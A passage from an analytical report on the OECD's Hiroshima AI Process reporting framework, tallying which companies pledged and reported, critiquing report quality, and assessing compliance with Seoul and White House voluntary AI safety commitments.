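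Version 2.0 does much of this. The OECD (2026) refined it through a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It now distinguishes between model developers, application developers (which build products on top of models) and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. A hospital that uses a supplier's diagnostic model, for example, should no longer have to explain how the supplier trained it. The OECD also simplified the form for small and medium-sized firms and linked it to a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so that organisations can point to the ones they use.

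Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. This makes reports easier to compare, but not more reliable. Ticking a box takes less thought than writing a paragraph, so the descriptions are still more useful.

The new version of the reporting framework includes specific questions about AI agents, including how organisations assess their risks. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy agents.

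When it announced version 2.0, the OECD said the revisions would extend the framework "beyond large model developers". That is sensible if small firms and deployers can learn from one another's reports. However, it makes the total number of reports a poorer guide to whether the Code is reaching the companies it was written for, because the total can rise without any more reports from developers of advanced models.

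### Matching pledges to reports

The first 13 companies to pledge, in February 2025, all reported that year, 12 of them in the first batch. Amazon's report is dated 31 October, six and a half months after the OECD's target date.

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the 19 organisations in the first batch of reports, two more than CAIDP counted. TELUS Digital followed in May, then Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, Abeja and Infosys between October and December, bringing the 2025 total to 25. The catalogue has no reports from the first five months of 2026.

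More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch on 28 May. The next day the G7 ministers cited "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. The OECD had published no new report since December, so this engagement still consisted largely of pledges.

By the end of September, 31 organisations had reported. Many of them were not among the 50 that had pledged to report, so dividing 31 by 50 does not give the share of pledges kept, and the resulting figure of about 60% is not a completion rate.

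The OECD's list of pledges appears to have 56 entries, 55 of them named. The unnamed entry is probably Google, since it sits between Fujitsu and H Company in an alphabetical list. The catalogue also includes an American report from 2026 with no company name, as is the case for Google's 2025 report. The comparison below assumes that the unnamed pledge and the unnamed 2026 report are Google's, and that "One Malt" on the pledge list is the French freelancing platform Malt.

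| | Pledged by May 2026 | Did not pledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported June–September 2026 | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Reported October–November 2026 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| No report by 30 November 2026 | 35 | – | – |

Of 56 organisations, 21 (38%) had kept their pledge. Excluding Google, it was 20 of 55 (36%). Ten organisations that were not on the list also reported by September, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT.

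The other 35 could still keep their pledge, because it had no deadline. They include Amazon, Mistral, SoftBank, the consulting firm Capgemini and the online retailer Zalando. The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next analysis, and has since said that it will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027. If most of the 35 have filed nothing by the middle of 2027, it will be fair to call the pledges largely unkept.

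Retention from the first year was better, with 16 of the 25 organisations from 2025 reporting again in 2026, still counting Google. Another 19 organisations joined them. Ten of the newcomers are from France, which had none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris at an event run by Tech7, a group that represents the technology industry at the G7. Local recruitment probably explains some of the increase, though the simpler form may also have helped. Britain and Italy are now the only G7 countries with no organisation in the catalogue.

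### Which leading developers have reported

The table shows the position on 30 November 2026.

| Developer | 2025 report | Pledge for version 2.0 | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
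| xAI | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | No | No | No |

The framework reaches some of the most important AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make many of the most capable models. But its reach among leading developers has hardly grown. Of those in the table, five reported in 2025 and probably five in 2026, with the Canadian developer Cohere in place of Amazon, while the total number of reports rose from 25 to 35. Most of the newcomers are deployers or smaller firms, such as Malt and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport.

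Meta and xAI are American, so they were eligible and evidently chose not to report. Both had signed the more demanding Seoul commitments, so a general dislike of voluntary promises does not explain their absence. Neither seems to have given a reason. Without penalties or clear demand from customers, a company may see little benefit in answering another questionnaire.

The Chinese laboratories' absence is harder to interpret because they were probably ineligible, whatever they thought of the Code. China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, and it was not among the countries adhering to the Recommendation in December 2023. Some Chinese developers did sign the Seoul commitments, so at least some are willing to make public safety promises alongside Western developers.

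### Friends Group countries whose companies could not report

Some Friends Group countries meet none of the OECD's three conditions. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues identified 13 members whose organisations were excluded from version 1: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam.

Three of these, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, are doubtful cases. They belong to the EU, which adheres to the Recommendation as an institution, but it is unclear whether that makes companies in every member state eligible.

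The exclusion worked against Japan's aim of having more developers in each member country file reports. Thailand was helping to promote the Reporting Framework even though its own companies had not been allowed to submit the questionnaire. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's Action Plan lists the Thai foreign ministry, with the OECD and Japan, as a leader of workshops on the framework and the OECD's principles.

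Bogen and colleagues recommended admitting organisations from every Friends Group country, pointing to significant AI development in Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Governments can also make their organisations eligible by adhering to the Recommendation. Indonesia and Thailand are already seeking to join the OECD, which would have the same effect. But governments have been slow to adhere, so waiting for each country to do so could take a long time.

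Version 2.0 appears to keep the restriction. In June 2026, the rules on the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* page still required an organisation to be based in an eligible country. When the OECD announced that it was broadening participation, it described new kinds and sizes of organisation but no new countries.

The number of excluded countries may have changed since Bogen and colleagues counted them. The Friends Group had 57 countries then, and another 12 have since joined, some of which may not meet the conditions either. No organisation from the original 13 excluded countries had a report in the catalogue by 30 November 2026. An unchanged rule would explain this, but it is also possible that few organisations there have tried to report.

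## What the Hiroshima reports show about developers' conduct

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Readers can learn a good deal from them about what organisations say they do, but it is much harder to tell whether the Hiroshima process changed any of these practices. The table sets out four grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest, using the example of a developer that pays outsiders to report flaws in its models.

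| Grade | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An organisation describes a practice | The developer writes that it pays outsiders who find flaws |
| Testimony | A participant states that reporting helped | Its staff tell an interviewer that the questionnaire made them improve the scheme |
| Documented change | Dated records show the practice before and after | The developer had no scheme in January and opened one in June |
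| Comparative change | Participants changed more than similar non-participants | More reporting developers than similar non-reporting ones opened a scheme in the same period |

These grades concern influence rather than compliance. Nearly everything researchers have found in the reports is description, with some testimony.

### The OECD's analysis of the first reports

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, written for the OECD, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the 19 submissions in the first batch and the one from TELUS Digital. They summarised the practices that organisations described under each of the questionnaire's seven themes. The reports were unverified, so any errors in them could carry over into the analysis.

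Many organisations said they used red-teaming or had AI tools test other AI systems. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced methods for evaluating them. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* found in the first 19 reports that smaller organisations paid more attention to risks in their own sector.

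Some findings were less favourable. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks, and those few were mainly large firms running pilots. Companies that sell to other businesses often gave information about their systems only to clients. Disclosure of training data was inconsistent, and organisations worked less with civil society than with universities and governments. These findings are probably more reliable than the favourable ones, because a company has little reason to understate its own efforts.

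These findings describe a single round of reports, so the OECD could not measure growth by comparing one year with another. OECD (2025) still announced the analysis under a headline about "growing transparency efforts", and the summary states that investment in AI safety "is growing". Individual organisations may have reported spending more than before, but that would be their own account of the trend.

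In the analysis, several participants also said that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is easy to believe, since the questionnaire covers subjects from insider threats to copyright and few people in a large company could answer all of it alone. Japan's communications ministry, on its *Reporting Framework* page, cites the same feedback as evidence of the framework's value for "internal capacity-building and coordination". But better coordination doesn't necessarily change how a company tests or releases a model, and none of the participants' remarks in the OECD's summary describes such a change.

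### Why companies reported

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies but including four American firms. They also held a meeting with companies and other interested groups in Tokyo in June 2025. In *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, they explain that a company's reasons for reporting depended on which of five audiences it was writing for.

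| Audience | Examples | What companies wanted |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | The OECD and the G7 | Visibility, and alignment with international norms |
| Policymakers | Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules |
| Business partners | Corporate clients and outside developers | Clear contracts and clear responsibility for risks |
| The public | Consumers, civil society and students looking for jobs | A reputation for ethical conduct |
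| Their own staff | Employees | A shared understanding of how the company governs AI |

Four of the five audiences are outside the company. A company can impress any of them by describing what it already does well, so these motives do not depend on the report changing anything. According to the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce, an American software company that filed in both years, likewise sees transparency as a way to compete. Salesforce also hopes the framework will reduce the number of overlapping schemes it has to deal with.

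The reports are also harder to compare because companies write them for different audiences. A company writing for regulators may emphasise committees and policies, while one writing for clients may emphasise contracts and security. Two companies with the same practices could therefore produce quite different reports.

Many interviewees said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it. The OECD received similar feedback, but this is only weak confirmation because both studies drew on the same 20 or so organisations. Neither study covered organisations that considered reporting and decided against it, which are the most likely to think reporting is a waste of time.

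### The dispute over scoring

At the Tokyo meeting, the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports. Several participants strongly objected, arguing that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and encourage those that did to write their reports to score well. The OECD adds that ranking could penalise honesty. A developer that admits it has no test for a particular risk might score lower than one that writes vaguely about "robust processes".

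The researchers largely accepted the objections. They concluded that any evaluation should be qualitative and consider context, and that companies deserve credit for choosing to be open. But the companies that would be scored had an interest in the outcome. Bogen and colleagues point out that reporting does less for a company's reputation if outsiders cannot tell good practice from bad, and that companies may resist comparisons that expose gaps in their own practice.

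The objection about honesty is strongest while nobody checks developers' answers, because confident writing would then earn a better score. It would be much weaker if an independent auditor checked them, because a developer that claimed a test it had never run could lose more than one that admitted not running it.

### The Brookings and CDT study

Bogen and colleagues, from the American think tank the Brookings Institution and the American non-profit the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), used a wider range of sources. They read 24 submissions, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil-society representatives, and staff of major developers and deployers. They deliberately included people whose organisations had not filed a report.

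The survey drew 110 responses from a convenience sample of people the team could easily reach through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness among AI professionals in general may well be lower, because people who have heard of a framework are more likely to answer a survey about it.

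Bogen and colleagues came close to asking about influence when they asked respondents whose organisations had filed whether completing the questionnaire had helped to "incentivize internal changes" to policy. Respondents could answer yes, maybe or no, and those who said yes could explain. The published study gives no tally of the answers. A tally would still have relied on respondents' own accounts, but the explanations could have named particular policies, which a researcher could then have dated.

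The study concludes that reporting can help organisations find gaps and bring their policies together. It also recommends that companies explain how their governance has changed, whether because of the framework or something else, which suggests that the first reports generally did not do this.

Brookings discloses that its general, unrestricted donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which have filed reports. One co-author, Joshua Meltzer, contributed as a Brookings senior fellow and had taken a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings. The study's criticisms are fairly blunt, and anyone can check them against the published reports. Its favourable conclusions, such as that the framework "provides significant value", rest more on the authors' judgement, so the disclosures matter more for them.

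### What was wrong with the answers

The most serious criticism is that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting. If a company writes that it "conducts regular adversarial testing", readers will assume the tests are already happening, when the company may only be planning to start them next year.

The reports also contained few figures. Organisations described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so outsiders could not judge the quality of the work.

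About a third of the submissions relied heavily on links to other documents, and some organisations used links in place of an answer. A similar share referred back to an earlier answer in the same report. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than their resources would have allowed and pointed readers to material they had already published.

The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a specific model. A reader who compares two answers about testing may therefore be comparing a general rule with how one product was tested.

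The questionnaire was partly to blame, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and companies answered that they did. On privacy, for instance, they tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they removed personal details from training data.

### What version 2.0 fixes

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* deals with some of these criticisms better than others.

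| Problem in the first reports | What the OECD changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plans mixed with existing practice | A "Not currently implemented" box for controls on agents, and a prompt to say whether ways of telling users about AI are planned or in testing | Most other questions make no such distinction |
| Few figures | Space after most questions to name the metrics used | The form asks for the metrics' names, not their results |
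| Links in place of answers | Tick-boxes, and descriptions that many questions require | Organisations can still fill a description with a link |
| Vague replies to yes-or-no questions | Lists of specific practices to choose from | A tick does not show how often or how well an organisation does something |
| No sign of which claims outsiders had checked | A box for independent red-teaming, and a question on whether a government AI institute took part | No request for an auditor's name, the date or the findings |

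Some of the new questions are much more specific. The OECD now asks who has the authority to approve a deployment, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place first. Outsiders can hold a company to a precise answer. If it writes that a named committee must approve every release, for example, a former employee could reveal that the committee never met.

The OECD also based parts of the form on other commitments. The form's notes cite the Seoul commitments on thresholds for severe risk, and company commitments from the New Delhi summit on testing models in more languages and publishing usage statistics. This spares companies some duplicated work, but it makes it harder to trace what influenced their conduct. If a developer reports that it has started testing in Swahili, a researcher cannot tell from the form whether the Hiroshima process, the New Delhi commitments or customers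 in Kenya prompted the change.

In both versions, the questions on risk, security, transparency, governance and labelling do not cover when or why an organisation adopted a practice. The reports describe what organisations do, and answers on those two points would do more than extra tick-boxes to document how that has changed.

### What the 2026 reports say about agents

The OECD has so far published two articles on the 31 reports it received between June and September 2026. The more detailed findings concern AI agents, which 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy. Their use ranges from a few internal research agents to features across thousands of product releases.

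According to the OECD, 20 of those 26 organisations (77%) report specific practices for identifying risks from agents, and 16 (62%) describe how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Only eight (31%) describe assessing risk across the whole system, including the tools the model can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports, as well as the model itself.

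The same model can be much more dangerous in one system than in another. A model that drafts emails for a person to approve can produce a bad draft. With access to the mail server, it can send that draft to 10,000 customers. A test of the model alone could give the same result in both cases. Assessing the whole system does not necessarily require a large staff. One of the eight, which has fewer than ten employees, checks which tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

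These figures are descriptive and probably depend on the form's design. The form has a box for agent-specific risk identification, which makes it easy to report. It has no equivalent box for assessing the whole system, so organisations had to bring that up themselves. Some that do it may not have mentioned it, so the true figure could be higher than eight. The form's design is less of an excuse for the six organisations that use or build agents but reported no specific way of identifying the risks.

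The figures also cannot show improvement, because version 1 had no question about agents. They are a baseline for later years.

Even on questions that appear in both versions, comparing the average report from 2025 with the average from 2026 would be misleading, because only 16 of the 31 organisations that reported in 2026 had also reported in 2025. If the nine that stopped reporting had weaker practices than the 15 that joined, the average would improve even if no organisation had changed its practices. It would be better to compare the reports of the 16 across both years, which the OECD could do in its next analysis.

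### Comparing one developer over time

Anthropic is one of the 16, and many of its policies have public dates, so we can test whether the practices in its report could be effects of the Code.

The first question on the 2025 form was how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which directs readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub. Anthropic did the same in 36 of its 39 answers. When asked about projects that support the UN's development goals, it directed readers to a section on how it aligns its models with human values, which is a different subject.

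Version 2.0 of the form has the same first question, with tick boxes and a follow-up on thresholds for severe risk. Anthropic's 2025 answer only points to the Hub, so this comparison uses versions of the Hub from before and after the OECD revised the form. Anthropic's wording on the 2026 form may differ.

In an earlier copy of the Hub, Anthropic said it would add security and deployment safeguards when its models reached certain capability thresholds. By June 2026, its *Voluntary Commitments* page referred to "capability and usage thresholds" that determine which safeguards the company requires. The page also described a second framework, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary measure that can go further than the law.

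Both changes are documented, but each has a better explanation than the Hiroshima process. The second framework exists because of legal requirements. The thresholds belong to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had restructured that February. Anthropic attributed the new version to lessons from "over two years of implementation" (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). In both copies of the Hub, Anthropic lists the Code as a "related commitment", alongside two sets of promises from Seoul. This shows that the company thinks its policy is relevant to the Code, but not that the Code led to the policy.

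The comparison also shows a problem with links that Bogen and colleagues noticed. The directions in the April 2025 report now lead to the current version of the Hub, so a reader could easily mistake the 2026 text for Anthropic's 2025 answer.

### Dating the practices against the Code

The next table compares the starting dates of the main practices in Anthropic's 2025 report with the date the G7 published the Code, 30 October 2023.

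| Practice | Started | Before or after the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status as a public benefit corporation | 2021 | Before |
| Model cards, which document a model's tests and limitations | July 2023 | Before |
| Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group | July 2023 | Before |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Before |
| Agreement among Forum members to share information on threats | March 2025 | After |
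| Transparency Hub | Early 2025 | After |

The Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example of a reported practice that the Code did not cause. Anthropic published the first version on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the Code existed. The policy, which all staff learn about when they join, closely matches what the Code recommends in action 5, so someone who read the Code and then the report could reasonably assume that Anthropic had adopted it in response.

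Companies' existing practices more plausibly influenced the Code than the reverse. Officials were drafting it for an industry whose leading companies had already made similar promises at the White House, and they may have written down what those companies were doing. Anthropic could in theory have been anticipating the Code, since the G7 ministers had released their ten candidate principles on 7 September, but that would have left only twelve days to write its policy.

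This kind of test can rule out some effects but not all. The Code cannot explain the first version of the policy, but it could have influenced later ones. It could also have made the company less willing to drop a practice, because someone might notice its absence from the next report. A practice kept for that reason looks the same as one the company would have kept anyway.

A change that came after the Code was not necessarily caused by it. Seventeen months after the G7 published the Code, the Forum's members signed the information-sharing agreement, which closely matches action 4. One of those members, Meta, has never filed a Hiroshima report, so reporting cannot have been necessary for this change. The Code itself might still have influenced all of the members.

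The Hiroshima process is more likely to have influenced the Hub. Anthropic opened the Hub at about the time the OECD opened the Reporting Framework, then used it to answer almost every question in the Framework. The company may have wanted a single place to respond to several sets of voluntary commitments, including the Code. If so, the Hiroshima process had some effect, but mainly on how the company presents information, since the model cards and scaling policy on the Hub are older.

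### What a proper comparison would need

Between 2023 and 2026 developers faced new laws, other voluntary commitments and more demanding customers, any of which could explain a change that followed the Code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that organisations in the first round of reports emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. Anthropic's second framework is a similar case involving California law.

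Meta and xAI are the obvious comparison group among large American developers because they did not take part in Hiroshima reporting. Both still published safety frameworks in 2025, so a researcher should not credit the reporting for similar frameworks at OpenAI or Google. But two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and both differ in many ways from the companies that reported.

The 35 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 but had not yet reported by the end of November 2026 may make a better comparison group. By pledging, they showed some of the same willingness as the organisations that filed. A researcher would have to treat Amazon separately, because it reported in 2025. Archived web pages could supply before-and-after records of testing, incident reporting and documentation.

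Selection would still be a problem, since organisations that file promptly may be better run anyway. Most of the 35 are also small companies or deployers, so the study could show whether completing the questionnaire helps a French start-up govern its AI, but it would reveal much less about the developers of the most advanced models.

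## Whether companies have kept other voluntary AI commitments

AI companies also signed commitments at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. These commitments are easier to check than support for the Hiroshima process, because each company accepted a list of promises under its own name. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories published the safety framework they had promised. On average, the White House signatories had published evidence for about half of what they had agreed to do.

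### What companies promised in Seoul

The safety framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 was only part of what companies promised in Seoul. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
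| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models are to them |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds |
| IV | Not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds |
| V | Keep improving its ability to do all this |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the promises, unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
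| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help to assess its models' risks |

The companies also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming and public reports on what their models can and cannot do. They kept the right to change their approach, but promised to announce and explain any changes.

### Who published a framework

Soon after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed the frameworks it could find in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

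| Result | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft, with a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Narrower document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document was a plan for managing severe risks from advanced models.

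The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test and reported on 19 February that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. It counted Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something.

The six companies without a framework had still not published one by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that two of them, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), had none in mid-2026 either. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, had listed Z.ai's framework as published in its November 2025 edition. That entry was probably a mistake, since other researchers found none a month later.

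Some of the six may have thought the commitments no longer applied to them. The text covers only "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several of these companies had fallen behind. But the promise to publish by the Paris summit did not depend on having such a model. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral told Axios the index penalises open models, and that users of these models can add the safety controls they need. This doesn't explain why Mistral did not publish the document it had promised, since Meta had also released open models and did publish a framework.

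The Seoul commitments are the best explanation for many of the frameworks that did appear. METR's first study of such policies, in August 2024, covered only three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Soon after the deadline, its list had grown to twelve. California had not yet passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's obligations for general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025. Some companies may have been preparing for the EU rules, and others may have wanted to match their competitors. But Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia probably would not all have published at about that time without the promise they made in Seoul. This reasoning does not apply to the three companies that already had policies.

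### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out much of what it had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records what each of the twelve policies contained in December 2025, and three of the elements correspond to paragraphs II and IV.

| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
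| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. These six companies make up 30% of the signatories, compared with the 60% that had published a framework. The 30% figure may slightly understate compliance, because METR looked for thresholds based on what a model can do, and the commitments also allowed thresholds based on estimates of risk.

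*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) judged the same twelve companies' frameworks in more detail, using 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

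Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods does not fully explain the low scores.

The frameworks were strongest on who decides whether a model can go ahead and on what basis, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They were much weaker on how much risk is acceptable, where every company scored below 25%, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

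These percentages do not measure how much of the Seoul text each company carried out. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the Seoul signatories never promised to manage risk the way a nuclear operator does. Stelling and colleagues mostly worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They published their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether any score is too high.

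A good framework also does not guarantee good conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version it published in August.

### How companies revised their promises

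By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks had included every element in the table above.

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed it to pause regardless of what other companies did. Under the new version, according to the reviewers, it would only consider a pause, and its decision would depend partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar ones. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

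The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach, so a revision is not in itself a broken promise. But paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do. A company would break that paragraph if it kept developing a model because a rival was doing so, even though it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. There is no public evidence that any of the four has done this, so for now they have weakened the promise without clearly breaking it.

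Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened the wording of their policies without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic's revisions are easier to follow because the company has published its reasons for them, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

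Competition is the most likely reason companies weakened their promises to pause, since some now say openly that their response depends on their rivals. Legal requirements, however, seem to have made the frameworks more detailed. The institute reports that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A framework can therefore become longer and more precise about procedure even as the company commits to less in an emergency.

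Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement, so this is a good reason to be cautious about them. It matters less for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

### Signatories and non-signatories

The index covers seven companies that signed in Seoul and two that did not.

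| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Five of the seven signatories published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories did. Three of those five already had a framework when they signed. Excluding them, two of the remaining four signatories published one, compared with neither of the non-signatories. These six companies are too few to show whether signing had an effect.

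Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but did not publish a framework, also received the same pair of grades as the two companies that never signed. Their grades may be slightly too high, because the reviewers gave companies without a framework some credit for signing safety commitments.

Alibaba and DeepSeek had also made commitments. Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes similar promises that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers made in China. These companies also work under Chinese law, which the institute thinks explains Alibaba's and Z.ai's grades better than any initiative of their own. Comparing signatories with non-signatories therefore partly means comparing American companies with Chinese ones.

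### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the following year. The commitments covered testing, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for people who report flaws, watermarking, public reports, research on risks to society, and the use of AI for problems such as climate change.

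In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The four indicators for the seventh commitment, for example, are whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company received one point for each indicator on which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters and settled the rest with their co-authors.

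The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). Nine of the other ten companies scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple scored 13%. These scores average over promises that almost every company kept and promises that almost none did.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
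| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks on the list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results, and the scores they report for individual companies fit the lower figure. The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. This is more surprising, since a company has good reason to advertise a reward it wants people to claim.

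Watermarking had the highest average, at 92%, but many companies received full marks only because they made no models that generate audio or images. The eight companies that made such models averaged about 84%.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish what they did. A company might protect its model weights very well and say nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons. Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies themselves had released, and left out journalism and leaks, so companies could raise or lower their own scores by choosing what to disclose. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

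The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect.

Competition explains the best results better than the commitments do. Wang and colleagues note that companies report what their models can do because it helps sell them. Companies did least on work that attracts few customers and is hard for outsiders to verify, such as protecting against insider threats. Industry cooperation may also have helped. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, but they are also among the richest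 developers.

Nobody seems to have repeated the scoring since, so the figures describe the position at the end of 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information on threats and dangerous capabilities under their 2025 agreement. The Forum did not say which companies had shared information or what it was about.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

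Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview on 25 March 2025 and said that it outperformed competing models by "meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House, under the G7's Code and in Seoul.

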